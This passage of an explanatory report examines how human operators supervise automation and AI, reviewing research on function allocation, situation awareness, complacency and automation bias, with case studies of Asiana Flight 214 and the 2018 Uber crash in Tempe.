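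Where the AI acts unless stopped, the operator must also look at the right time. Someone who checks the column every ten minutes would, on average, see about one in five settings before the AI applied them, or about six per shift. An alert for each setting would help, but it would interrupt the operator 32 times a shift, mostly for settings that need no correction.

The engineers should not necessarily choose the design with the least automation, because leaving the settings to operators would probably lose much of the steam saving seen at Yokkaichi and bring back the heavy workload. People also choose wrong settings. The table shows how each design weakens the operator's ability to catch errors. The engineers would have to weigh that loss against the benefits of automation or make up for it in some other way.

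### What nuclear guidance asks for

Nuclear regulators require designers to explain how they divide functions between people and machines. The NRC's main guide for reviewing this work is NUREG-0711, from 2012, in which Kovesdi and colleagues count nine criteria. Reviewers check, among other things, that the designers followed a structured process they can repeat when the plant changes, gave technical reasons for their choices, and considered backups, such as automation that acts if the operator does not. A companion guide, NUREG-0700, covers how displays should show what the automation is doing and which mode it is in. Kovesdi and colleagues found that the existing guidance was written mostly for entirely new designs, had few real examples from the United States, and did not explicitly address teamwork.

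In 2026 the NRC completed Part 53, a new set of rules for advanced reactors. *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, a section in the eCFR, the online text of US federal regulations, lets designers assign safety functions to people, automation, passive features such as cooling by gravity, and inherent characteristics such as a nuclear reaction that slows down as the reactor gets hotter. The section does not mention AI, which would presumably count as automation.

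*What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates such a division with a ruptured tube in a steam generator, where heat from the reactor turns water into steam. The reactor normally shuts down automatically, and the operator shuts it down if the automation fails. The operator then follows a procedure to isolate the damaged generator, while naturally circulating water cools the core. Nobody has to control this circulation, but it can still fail, for example if maintenance staff leave a bypass valve closed. Somebody then has to notice that the cooling is not working properly.

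Part 53 covers several things operators need to catch errors, but mostly outside its paragraph on function allocation. The plant must directly indicate the state of important equipment, such as whether a relief valve is open or closed. (At Three Mile Island, a light showed that the control system had sent a signal to close a relief valve, and operators took this to mean that the valve was closed.) Operators must be able to start a reactor shutdown immediately from where they work, and the plant must have training and proficiency programmes. The paragraph on function allocation requires designers to explain how they will assign the safety functions, but not to show that operators would notice a wrong automated action or keep the skill to correct it.

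These omissions matter because operators will have less to do. In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* (2026), NRC psychologists Morrow and Hughes Green expect operators of advanced reactors to perform few manual actions in routine operation. They also expect operators to lose cues such as vibration and sound and depend entirely on their displays, and they list maintaining operators' skills as one of the challenges. Some plants will not need operators to act in an accident, but even these must have staff who monitor the reactor continually. SSM, Sweden's nuclear regulator, cautions in *A Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Taxonomy for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)* (2026) that no reliable operating data yet support the assumption that small modular reactors need fewer operators. The NRC is preparing new guidance on function allocation, but in late August 2026 its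 *Research Information Letters* (2026) still gave no publication date for the guidance's technical basis.

### What the research on allocation covers

To prepare for that update, Dickerson and colleagues at the NRC reviewed research on function allocation published since 1983. They began with 8,729 sources and kept 123. More than 39% of these used purely qualitative methods, such as expert judgement, and nearly 25% used quantitative ones, such as simulations or measures of human performance. Of the 123 sources, 112 mentioned levels of automation and 111 discussed how to keep people in the loop.

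The review does not separately count the designers' methods that account for error detection or skill retention, so it is unclear how common such methods are. The figure of 111 is not a good substitute, because a paper can recommend keeping people involved without testing whether they notice errors, and can discuss workload without discussing skill. Dickerson and colleagues do describe deskilling as a common problem with highly automated systems.

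Dickerson and colleagues see little difference between the advanced adaptive automation in the papers they reviewed and agentic AI, except that agentic AI also has the authority to make decisions. Nearly all the papers that discussed keeping people in the loop recommended that people keep that authority, and that only people make decisions where the risk is high. Dickerson and colleagues say this is because current machines lack sufficient judgement and expertise. That reason will become weaker as AI improves, but someone or something independent will still need to check the AI's decisions for as long as it can make serious mistakes.

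The papers overwhelmingly favoured moderate automation, which the review identifies with levels 5 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The review describes level 6 as the machine acting, informing the operator and then allowing a limited time to intervene. In the National Research Council's version, the operator has time to veto the action before it happens. At a distillation column, an operator could stop a wrong setting before it took effect under the Council's version, but would have to reverse it under the review's.

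The review also reports the argument that moderate automation prevents deskilling because people keep the higher-level tasks, such as making decisions. But at levels 5 and 6 the machine chooses what to do, and the operator only approves or vetoes the choice. In the column example, the operator has lost most of the practice in choosing settings at those levels. The wide agreement among the papers does not settle the question, since most of the qualitative methods derive from Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the 2000 model or both.

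## How passive monitoring reduces situation awareness

An operator who only approves or vetoes a machine's choices loses practice in choosing and also tends to know less about the current state of the process, which leaves them less to compare the machine's output with. An operator is out of the loop when they no longer take an active part in a process and must work out its current state before they can intervene. Bainbridge described this problem without measuring it. Experimenters have since measured it, but they disagree about how far their results apply to professionals in real control rooms.

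### Acting and watching

Suppose the liquid level in a distillation column is too high, and an operator opens the outlet valve slightly. To choose the setting, they had to look at the level and the flows and roughly predict what would happen, perhaps that the level would fall a little over the next ten minutes. If it does not fall, they know something is wrong. The outlet may be partly blocked, the level sensor may be faulty, or more liquid may be entering than they thought. Because the operator decided when to move the valve and how far, they can also tell fairly well which changes in the level came from their own action and which need another explanation.

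An operator who watches an AI adjust a valve on a column can see the same numbers as one who adjusts it by hand. But the watching operator doesn't have to predict the result, so they may not be surprised when a level fails to fall. Unless the display explains why the AI moved the valve, they also have little basis for predicting what should happen next. People also remember what they worked out themselves better than what they only read, which psychologists call the generation effect. An operator who spends a shift choosing valve settings should therefore remember more of the column's recent behaviour than one who sees the same settings on a screen.

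An operator who monitors two valves instead of adjusting them has more time to notice problems elsewhere in the plant. They could end up knowing more overall, but that depends largely on what they do with the spare attention. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving research, found that when drivers using either kind of automation turned to other tasks, their situation awareness was worse than in manual driving. Drivers have more opportunity to do so in highly automated driving, because adaptive cruise control still requires them to attend to the road.

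### Asiana Flight 214

On 6 July 2013 Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777 with 307 people on board, struck the seawall in front of a runway at San Francisco International Airport. Three passengers died. The pilots had been relying on the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power to hold a chosen speed, and did not realise that it had stopped controlling the speed.

The weather was clear, but the radio signal that normally guides aircraft down to that runway was out of service, so the crew were making a visual approach. They were too high, so the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode for changing altitude, intending to descend faster. The crew had already set 3,000 feet as the altitude to climb to if they abandoned the landing, so the aircraft began to climb towards it. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In that mode, pulling the levers back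 switched the autothrottle to HOLD, which meant it left the levers where they were and no longer maintained speed.

The crew wanted to fly the final approach at 137 knots. The aircraft slowed to that speed at about 500 feet and, with its engines idling, continued to slow. According to the NTSB, the pilots realized at about 200 feet that they were too low and too slow, but they did not try to abandon the landing until they were below 100 feet. By then it was too late for the aircraft to climb away.

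The autothrottle worked as its designers intended. The display showed the HOLD label and the falling speed, and the levers were visibly at idle. The pilot flying believed that the autothrottle would keep the aircraft from getting too slow, so he had little reason to check. He was controlling the aircraft's pitch by hand but was out of the loop for speed, the one variable he thought a machine was handling. If he had been setting the power himself, he would presumably have had to keep checking the speed to know how much power to use.

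The crash shows that an operator can lose track of what automation is doing even when it works as programmed. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, argues that the main job of human-factors specialists is to specify how the interface shows the crew what the automation is doing, including when it "performs as designed" and an accident or incident still follows. However, one crash is not enough to determine how much the automation contributed. The NTSB also blamed the crew's handling of the descent and their delay in abandoning the landing, and listed the automation's complexity and gaps in Boeing's documentation and the airline's training as contributing factors.

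### How researchers measure situation awareness

The best-known method is the situation awareness global assessment technique, or SAGAT, which Endsley developed. The researcher first works out, usually with experts, what an operator needs to know at different points in the task. Participants then perform the task in a simulator. The researcher freezes the simulation at moments participants cannot predict, blanks the displays and asks questions. The simulator records the true state, so the researcher can mark each answer right or wrong before resuming the task.

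For a distillation column, the questions might be:

| Level of awareness | Question during the freeze |
|---|---|
| Perception | What is the liquid level now? |
| Understanding | Is more liquid entering the column than leaving it? |
| Prediction | If nobody changes a setting, will the product still meet its specification in ten minutes? |

Scoring each level separately shows where awareness fails. An operator who answers only the first question correctly would gain little from a better view of the level gauge.

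Freezing the exercise interrupts the task, and professionals do not always welcome a pause when the exercise is realistic. Blank screens also turn the questions into a test of memory. Some researchers think awareness is partly knowing where to look, so they prefer to leave the displays on and ask questions while the work continues.

Questionnaires are easier, but people cannot report what they do not know they missed. The Asiana pilots might have rated their awareness highly until the last half-minute of the flight. Researchers can also infer poor awareness from mistakes, such as following wrong advice from a machine. Mistakes are a reasonable measure of performance, but researchers who infer poor awareness from them cannot then use the same mistakes as evidence that poor awareness caused them.

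### Two experiments on taking over

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a car navigation task with help from an expert system. The five levels of help ranged from none, through recommendations, to full automation of the decision. The expert system then failed, and the participants had to decide for themselves.

Situation awareness was lower with more automation, and participants with low awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Participants still perceived the basic facts of the situation but understood less clearly what those facts meant for their decision. Those who kept some control over the decision lost less awareness than those who handed it over completely.

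Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was "most likely responsible" for the drop in situation awareness. That fits the results, particularly the finding that people still perceived the information. If they had stopped looking, perception should have suffered too. But the experiment varied the automation, and Endsley and Kiris inferred from the results how actively people were thinking.

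A second experiment gave a less clear result. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber divided a simulated control task into four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Thirty participants worked at several levels of automation, each assigning these functions differently to the person, the computer or both. The automation failed several times, and the researchers measured how well participants recovered.

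While the automation worked, people benefited most when the computer carried out the chosen actions. But when the automation failed, those who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered worse. Automating the selection of options lowered workload and raised situation awareness, although performance improved only slightly. Having people and the computer generate options together was worse than having either do it alone.

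The 1995 and 1999 results are hard to reconcile with a simple account in which less activity reduces awareness and so slows recovery. Awareness and recovery worsened together in the 1995 study, whereas in the 1999 study awareness rose when the computer took over one function and recovery suffered when it took over another. This may be because the 1999 task changed continually, so operators who no longer had to choose could spend that time looking at the situation. The results also suggest that designers need to consider which activities an operator gives up, as well as how many.

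### Combining 18 experiments

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation, to test what they call the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later illustrated the effect in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation), using the example of software that helps surgeons keep track of where they are inside a patient. The more the software does, the faster and more accurately the surgeon should work when it is right, and the worse the consequences should be when it is wrong or stops working.

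A meta-analysis normally averages effect sizes across studies, but few of the 18 studies reported them. The team instead ranked the designs within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau (τ), which measures how consistently two rankings agree. In its simplest form, it compares every pair of designs. A pair counts as +1 if the more automated design had the higher score and −1 if it had the lower one, and τ is the total divided by the number of pairs. For example, three designs make three pairs, so if two pairs count as +1 and one as −1, τ is (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33. τ ranges from −1, when every increase in automation lowered the score, to 1, when every increase raised it.

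| Measure | Experiments | Average τ | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | below 0.001 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

The p-value is the chance of getting an average at least this far from zero, in the predicted direction, if the degree of automation made no difference. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. By that standard, the evidence for the benefit in routine work is strong, and the evidence for the harm after a breakdown is reasonably good. The loss of situation awareness is only just significant. Five of the 11 experiments found this loss, four found no effect, and two, including the 1999 experiment, found the reverse.

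These figures also do not measure how large the effects were. A τ of −0.34 does not mean that people performed 34% worse, and a tiny but consistent delay could produce the same τ as a disastrous one.

The most influential result comes from six experiments in which the more automated designs selected actions as well as analysing information. In these, the average τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. The team concluded that people are much more vulnerable once a machine takes over some or all of the decisions about what to do, because making those decisions helps them stay aware of the situation. If so, a display that predicts the level in a column should do less harm than one that recommends a valve setting.

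The figure of −0.90 is uncertain because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, and Manzey and Onnasch worked on both. The direction is plausible, but two experiments from overlapping teams cannot establish that a sharp boundary exists at this point.

If the boundary is real, medium automation may already be past it, since the machine selects the action at levels 5 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Endsley and Kiris's results had suggested that medium automation was the best compromise. Onnasch and her co-authors doubted this because they found no degree of automation that had the benefits without drawbacks. They advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever being able to take over matters a great deal.

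The meta-analysis is also limited as evidence on error detection. Its measure of performance after a breakdown covers automation failures, in which the automation stopped completely and people had to do the task by hand. Cases where people followed wrong advice, or missed a problem that the automation had not flagged, were counted in the situation awareness measure, along with answers to questions like those above. The stronger evidence is therefore about taking over from a machine that has stopped, while the evidence about noticing that a running machine is wrong is part of the weaker result and cannot be separated from the other measures of awareness.

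### Does it happen to professionals?

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, and only three used experts at the task. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, therefore tested the effect with licensed nuclear operators. Crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant. They used a computerised procedure system that had a manual version and three increasingly automated ones. Situation awareness rose with more automation, although it was predicted to fall. Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect on workload or on performance when something failed.

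They had reached similar conclusions from earlier work at the Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describe several other simulator studies:

- In 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% power while the operators supported it when systems failed. The researchers searched the recordings, logs and interviews for moments when a crew was out of the loop. They narrowed these down to 17 probable cases, but after experts had examined them concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent.
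- In a French simulator in 2002, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on awareness, workload or performance when something failed. Most of the participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone, and they did not have to use the procedure system.
- In data from a 1998 study, the researchers tried to calculate how automated six realistic scenarios had been. Depending on the formula, they could justify almost any answer.

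The 1998 result raises a problem for the whole debate, because it may not be possible to put a real control room on a single scale from less to more automation. An experimenter can build three versions of a program and rank them, but in a working plant, dozens of controllers, interlocks and automatic sequences start and stop as conditions change, and the operators' tasks change with them. In an earlier exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind rather than in degree, and doubted that anyone could use data from simple systems to predict performance in complex ones.

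Wickens, Onnasch, Sebok and Manzey replied that the 2020 experiment was not a proper test. Their most important objection is that the simulated fault was a valve in the plant's pressure relief system that failed to close, while the procedure system kept working. In the terms used here, the crews faced neither an automation error nor an automation failure. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the aid itself fails or gives wrong advice, and a more automated aid that keeps working might well help a crew deal with a faulty valve.

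Wickens and colleagues also questioned the measure of awareness, which asked the operators which plant parameters were important. An operator may know that the position of a valve matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The answers could therefore reflect licensed operators' extensive general knowledge of the plant rather than awareness of its current state. The experiment didn't measure routine performance, so it could not show whether gains in normal work came with losses elsewhere. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment might also have missed a real difference in how they handled the failure.

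The operators' own ratings also point the other way. Operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty and worse cooperation with the system when it was more automated. The 2018 presentation, which appears to describe the same experiment, gives p-values of 0.01 or less for both ratings and 0.05 for the rise in measured awareness. The evidence against the lumberjack effect was therefore statistically weaker than the ratings that agree with it. Ratings are subjective, and crews may dislike a system that does them no harm, but these were the only measure in which operators were asked directly about being out of the loop.

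In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection and kept their conclusion that there is little evidence for the effect in complex work.

There is indeed little evidence that the trade-off affects professionals. The meta-analysis shows it mainly among students doing fairly simple tasks. Professionals may respond differently because they know the plant well, work in crews whose members can correct one another, and follow procedures that make them check the plant's condition. But a lack of evidence for the effect is not good evidence that professionals are immune to it, and the nuclear experiment provides almost no evidence about whether they would notice a wrong instruction from the procedure system. Some other nuclear research has also produced different results. Tao (2021) studied emergency procedures at different levels of automation and found that highly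 automated procedures gave good performance and lower mental workload but reduced situation awareness.

A better test would give licensed crews several versions of the same aid, have it recommend a wrong step without warning, and record how often and how quickly they objected. It would also include correct recommendations, to measure the false-alarm rate. Freezing the simulator shortly before the wrong step would show whether the crews who caught it had known more about the state of the plant. Until someone runs such a test, a company that automates the choice of actions has reason to expect some loss of awareness but cannot reliably predict how much its own operators will lose.

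### AI systems

AI decision aids often present a conclusion, such as a diagnosis or a recommended action, more prominently than the evidence. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that designers who mean to support the user's analysis often automate it by accident. The user then becomes a passive supervisor, with less reason to think the case through. This would be the passive processing that Endsley and Kiris proposed in 1995, but it would occur when interpreting the evidence as well as when deciding what to do.

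Holmberg and colleagues present this as an argument, and some other recent work also relies on older experiments. Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* to see what they imply for office software. They repeat the warning that more automation reduces workload but risks lowering situation awareness and increasing missed failures. They also note that most of the research concerns people controlling technical systems, often in emergencies, and question how much of it applies to office work.

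Moving from older automation to AI changes the operator's task less in a control room. An AI that moves the valves at Yokkaichi removes the same activity as an older controller would, and an operator needs the same knowledge to take over from it. But operators may find the AI harder to predict, because its movements follow no rule they could have learned. The plant could test this on its simulator by blanking the screens during a quiet hour and asking the operators where the two valves are, which way the level is moving and what the AI will probably do next.

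## Why operators check reliable automation less and follow its errors

An operator can understand a process well and still miss an automation error. Suppose an AI at a distillation column recommends an outflow that is too low, and the flow meters show more liquid entering than leaving. An operator near the end of a long, quiet shift may glance at the meters without noticing the mismatch. An operator busy with a pump elsewhere may not check the meters, because the AI has been right for months. A deferential operator may notice the mismatch but decide that the AI is probably right.

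Psychologists call the tired operator's decline in attention during a long watch the vigilance decrement. The busy operator is complacent if they check the AI less often than its real error rate warrants. The deferential operator shows automation bias, which means following a machine's wrong advice or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. A rest break might help the tired operator but would do little for the deferential one.

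Operators make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, such as by typing the AI's bad setting into the control system, and an error of omission when they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The officers of the Royal Majesty made an error of omission when they sailed on for more than a day while the autopilot's position alarm stayed silent. The cause of an omission can't be determined from the omission alone, because a tired or complacent operator would also have done nothing.

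### Long watches

Newer driving research fits Bainbridge's claim that people can watch effectively for only half an hour. People who monitor a simulated, partly automated car for 40 minutes detect fewer hazards as the drive goes on, and they do worse when the monitoring is more demanding.

These drivers also report high workload and stress, which boredom alone would not explain. One explanation is that watching for rare events uses up a limited supply of attention, so the job is tiring even if it looks restful. Distrusting the machine would not prevent this fatigue, because an operator who expects it to fail at any moment still has to keep watching.

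### Reliability and competing tasks

Tiredness cannot explain the results of the best-known experiment on complacency. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which participants were supposed to catch.

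For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes with the automation, participants whose routine had constant reliability caught substantially fewer of its misses than those whose routine alternated. Both groups had worked for the same time, so a general decline in attention would have affected both.

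When monitoring was their only task, participants caught the malfunctions the automation missed very efficiently, whether or not its reliability was constant. They were therefore able to see the malfunctions, but overlooked them when they also had to fly the aircraft and manage its fuel, and when the automation's steady behaviour gave them no reason to check it again. The study compared constant with changing reliability, rather than a good machine with a bad one, which suggests that people relax once they think they know how a machine behaves.

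Parasuraman and colleagues inferred complacency from the missed malfunctions, and did not show that participants looked at the display less than they should have. The automation also erred far more often than most operators would tolerate at work. But the role of competing tasks has held up in other settings. Merat and Louw describe a driving simulator study of "silent" failures, in which the automation stopped steering without a warning. In one drive, participants only had to read message signs along the road. In the other, they also searched for shapes on a screen near the gear shift. With the extra task, they left their lane significantly more often after the failure and took longer to take control. (This is not complacency in the strict sense, because the experimenters had told them to do the extra task.)

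### Following a wrong diagnosis

Finding out why people follow bad advice is harder, because researchers have to know what people checked before following it. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an alarm sounded and the student had to diagnose the fault and order the right repair. Each tank level, flow reading and history graph stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, and disappeared again after ten seconds, so the computer could record every check.

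Three groups of 14 participants had an automated aid, and a fourth group had none. For one group the aid only diagnosed the fault, for another it also listed the actions to take, and for the third it carried out those actions once the participant agreed. The researchers told the aided groups that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults correctly and one wrongly.

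| Situation | Participants who made the right diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Aid right | About 100% |
| No aid, ordinary faults | About 91% |
| Aid wrong | At most 57% (24 of 42 rejected its diagnosis) |
| No aid, same fault | 93% (13 of 14) |

The last two rows matter most because they compare people facing the same fault. Nearly everyone without an aid could diagnose it, but 18 of the 42 participants with an aid accepted its wrong answer. Results did not differ significantly between the three versions of the aid, but with 14 people in each group, the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

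The click records show that 7 of these 18 participants had not finished checking. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, and accepted it anyway. They spent about as long on each reading as usual, whereas participants who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid.

Those 11 people may have noticed the contradiction and dismissed it, or they may have looked at the numbers without taking them in, like the radiologists who looked straight at the gorilla. After a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues concluded that both can happen, as well as incomplete checking. A company's log of which screens its operators open can therefore reveal skipped checks, but an opened screen doesn't prove that the operator checked the information on it.

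The proportions vary a lot between experiments. In two earlier studies with the same kind of simulation, 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of those who did had not checked it properly. Each participant in the 2012 experiment saw only one wrong diagnosis, so its figures of 11 and 7 are a rough guide at best.

Professionals make these errors too. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice on either the wings or the tail. An aid helped them when it was right, but when it was wrong they did worse than pilots without one, even though they could feel from the aircraft's movements that the aid's information did not fit. Here the type of aid did matter, since wrong information hurt more when the aid also recommended what to do. This agrees with the warning from Onnasch and colleagues about automating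 the choice of actions.

### An explanation based on attention

Parasuraman and Manzey argued in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on attention. When an operator has several tasks and a machine keeps getting one of them right, the operator gains by moving attention to the others. Nothing bad happens, so they keep doing it, and when the machine makes an error, they are looking elsewhere. Attention can also lapse while an operator checks a piece of advice. They look at the right reading but give it little thought because they already expect it to match the advice.

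Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners. They concluded that practice alone does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. The life-support experiment fits this conclusion, since the researchers had warned every aided participant and 43% still followed the wrong diagnosis.

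Training can still make a difference, even though it does not prevent the problem. In the earlier life-support studies, participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked it more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it could. Seeing an error gives operators new evidence about the machine, which an instruction to stay alert does not.

A weakness of this explanation is that attention is easy to invoke after the fact. If a researcher infers inattention from a missed error and then uses it to explain that error, the argument is circular. The click records avoid this problem for skipped checks because they measure whether operators looked separately from the result. They help less with the 11 people who looked at everything, for whom a lapse of attention is only one possible explanation.

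### Why people miss rare errors even when they look

Even operators who examine every output carefully tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, partly because of their response criterion. The operator in the earlier example had a sensitivity (d′) of 2.49. If half of all outputs were wrong, this operator, using the criterion that minimizes mistakes, would catch about 89% of the errors and object to about 11% of the correct outputs.

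If only 1% of outputs are wrong, an operator who keeps the same criterion would make about 107 mistakes in 1,000 outputs, nearly all of them false alarms. To make as few mistakes as possible, the operator should demand much stronger evidence before judging an output wrong. They would then make only about 8 mistakes in 1,000, but they would catch just 27% of the wrong outputs, even though their skill had not changed.

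This is sensible if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the original criterion is the right one. But people can drift towards the stricter criterion without deciding to, because almost every objection they raise turns out to be wrong.

People also learn to give up sooner when their searches rarely find anything. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search images for tools, much as a baggage screener looks for weapons. Participants missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. This probably affects real inspection work, where targets are often even rarer. In a Swedish breast-screening trial, for example, standard reading found 5 cancers per 1,000 women.

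Because operators check reliable automation less, improving a machine can leave as many errors uncaught as before. If an AI makes 10 errors in 1,000 outputs and the operator catches 80% of them, 2 get through. If a better version makes 5 and the operator catches only 50%, 2 or 3 get through. The operator has fewer errors to correct, but the people affected by the uncaught errors are no safer.

### When checking less makes sense

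Operators have other work to do, and most of what a reliable machine produces is right, so checking all of it may waste time. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed error does not prove complacency, because an operator with several things to watch will sometimes be looking at the wrong one even if they divide their attention perfectly. A researcher has to work out how much checking would have been right before calling an operator complacent.

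Manzey and colleagues did this by listing the readings that a participant needed to verify each diagnosis. On average, the aided participants opened 93.5% of them, and this share did not fall over time. They gradually stopped opening readings that were relevant but not needed, which looks more like efficiency than complacency. Some of their checks were incomplete, mostly on the hardest faults, where a full check also required them to intervene in the system.

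Relying on the aid also improved accuracy overall. If everyone who rejected the wrong diagnosis then found the right one, aided participants diagnosed about 98% of the 19 faults correctly, compared with about 91% for people working alone. At these rates, people would do better without an aid only if it were wrong more than about one time in five.

A check is worth making if it saves more, on average, than it costs:

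chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × cost of missing it > cost of the check

Suppose checking a valve setting takes 2 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and a missed error takes 10 hours to fix. If 1 setting in 1,000 is wrong, a check saves about half a minute of repair time on average, which is less than the check takes, so it isn't worth making. If 1 in 100 is wrong, it saves nearly 5 minutes, so the check is worth making. But if an independent alarm would catch 90% of those errors anyway, the check again saves only about half a minute.

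Skipping checks may be reasonable when other safeguards exist, but it may be reckless if the operator is the only safeguard. Operators also need to know roughly how often the machine is wrong. An operator who believes the error rate is 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 100 will skip checks that they should make, and may not discover the mistake because they are not checking. The person who saves time by skipping a check is also not always the person harmed by the error.

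### Advice from AI systems

Experiments with AI advice in medicine repeat the older pattern, although few of them compare right advice, wrong advice and no advice on the same cases. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, very experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 82% of the time, and inexperienced ones about 80%. When it was wrong, these figures fell to about 46% and 20%, so experience reduced the effect of wrong advice but did not eliminate it.

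Nobody in that experiment read the mammograms without suggestions, so the results cannot show how much of the drop came from the bad advice and how much from differences between the images. The life-support experiment could isolate the effect of bad advice because it included an unaided group.

Later research has extended the result without settling how large the effect is. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that readers' accuracy also fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer, which is the situation that leads to errors of omission. In another trial, wrong advice from an AI model misled physicians even though they had been through training in AI literacy. That agrees with what Parasuraman and Manzey said about training. However, Sánchez rates the evidence of harm as weak, because it comes from single studies or from studies with limited designs,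 and does not establish how big the effects are or how long they last. (The review itself has one author, who selected the studies by judgement rather than by a systematic procedure.)

The evidence that AI helps on average in cancer screening is stronger. The Swedish trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to screening with or without AI support. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and there was no difference in how often healthy women were correctly cleared. These figures include the cases in which the AI was wrong. Automation bias can therefore cause harm when the AI errs, even though people using the AI do better overall.

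Doctors can also rely on an AI too little. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. The physicians either did not get the same answers from the model or did not accept them, so telling them to be more sceptical would hardly have helped.

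The problem takes a different form with AI agents, which repeatedly ask for permission as they work. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also cite early evidence that experienced software developers take shortcuts when they supervise coding agents, such as trusting that the agent will do what its plan says, or assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Most of this evidence comes from office work and some of it is self-reported, but an operator who has to press "accept" 32 times a shift is in much the same position.

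### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee was in the driver's seat to supervise the software. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), she had to watch the road and the software, keep her hands just above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake, take over in an emergency, and report unusual events on a tablet. Uber had previously put two operators in each car, but by the time of the crash it used one.

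Uber had also designed the car to rely heavily on her. Its engineers worried that the software would brake violently for hazards that were not there. When the software detected an emergency, it therefore delayed braking for one second so that it could verify the hazard or the operator could take over. It did not alert her during that second. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the impact.

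The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic brakes, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies thought the radars might interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact, and automatic braking alone would have prevented the collision in 17 of the 20.

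| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Keeps changing the classification and discards her earlier movements each time, so it cannot predict her path | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds off braking, with no alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
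| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator steers | Starts to steer |

This was an automation error because the software was running throughout, and the operator's mistake was one of omission. She had looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, or nearly 11 minutes. According to her phone records, she was streaming a television show. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds at a stretch on the same section of road. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least reduce the force of the impact.

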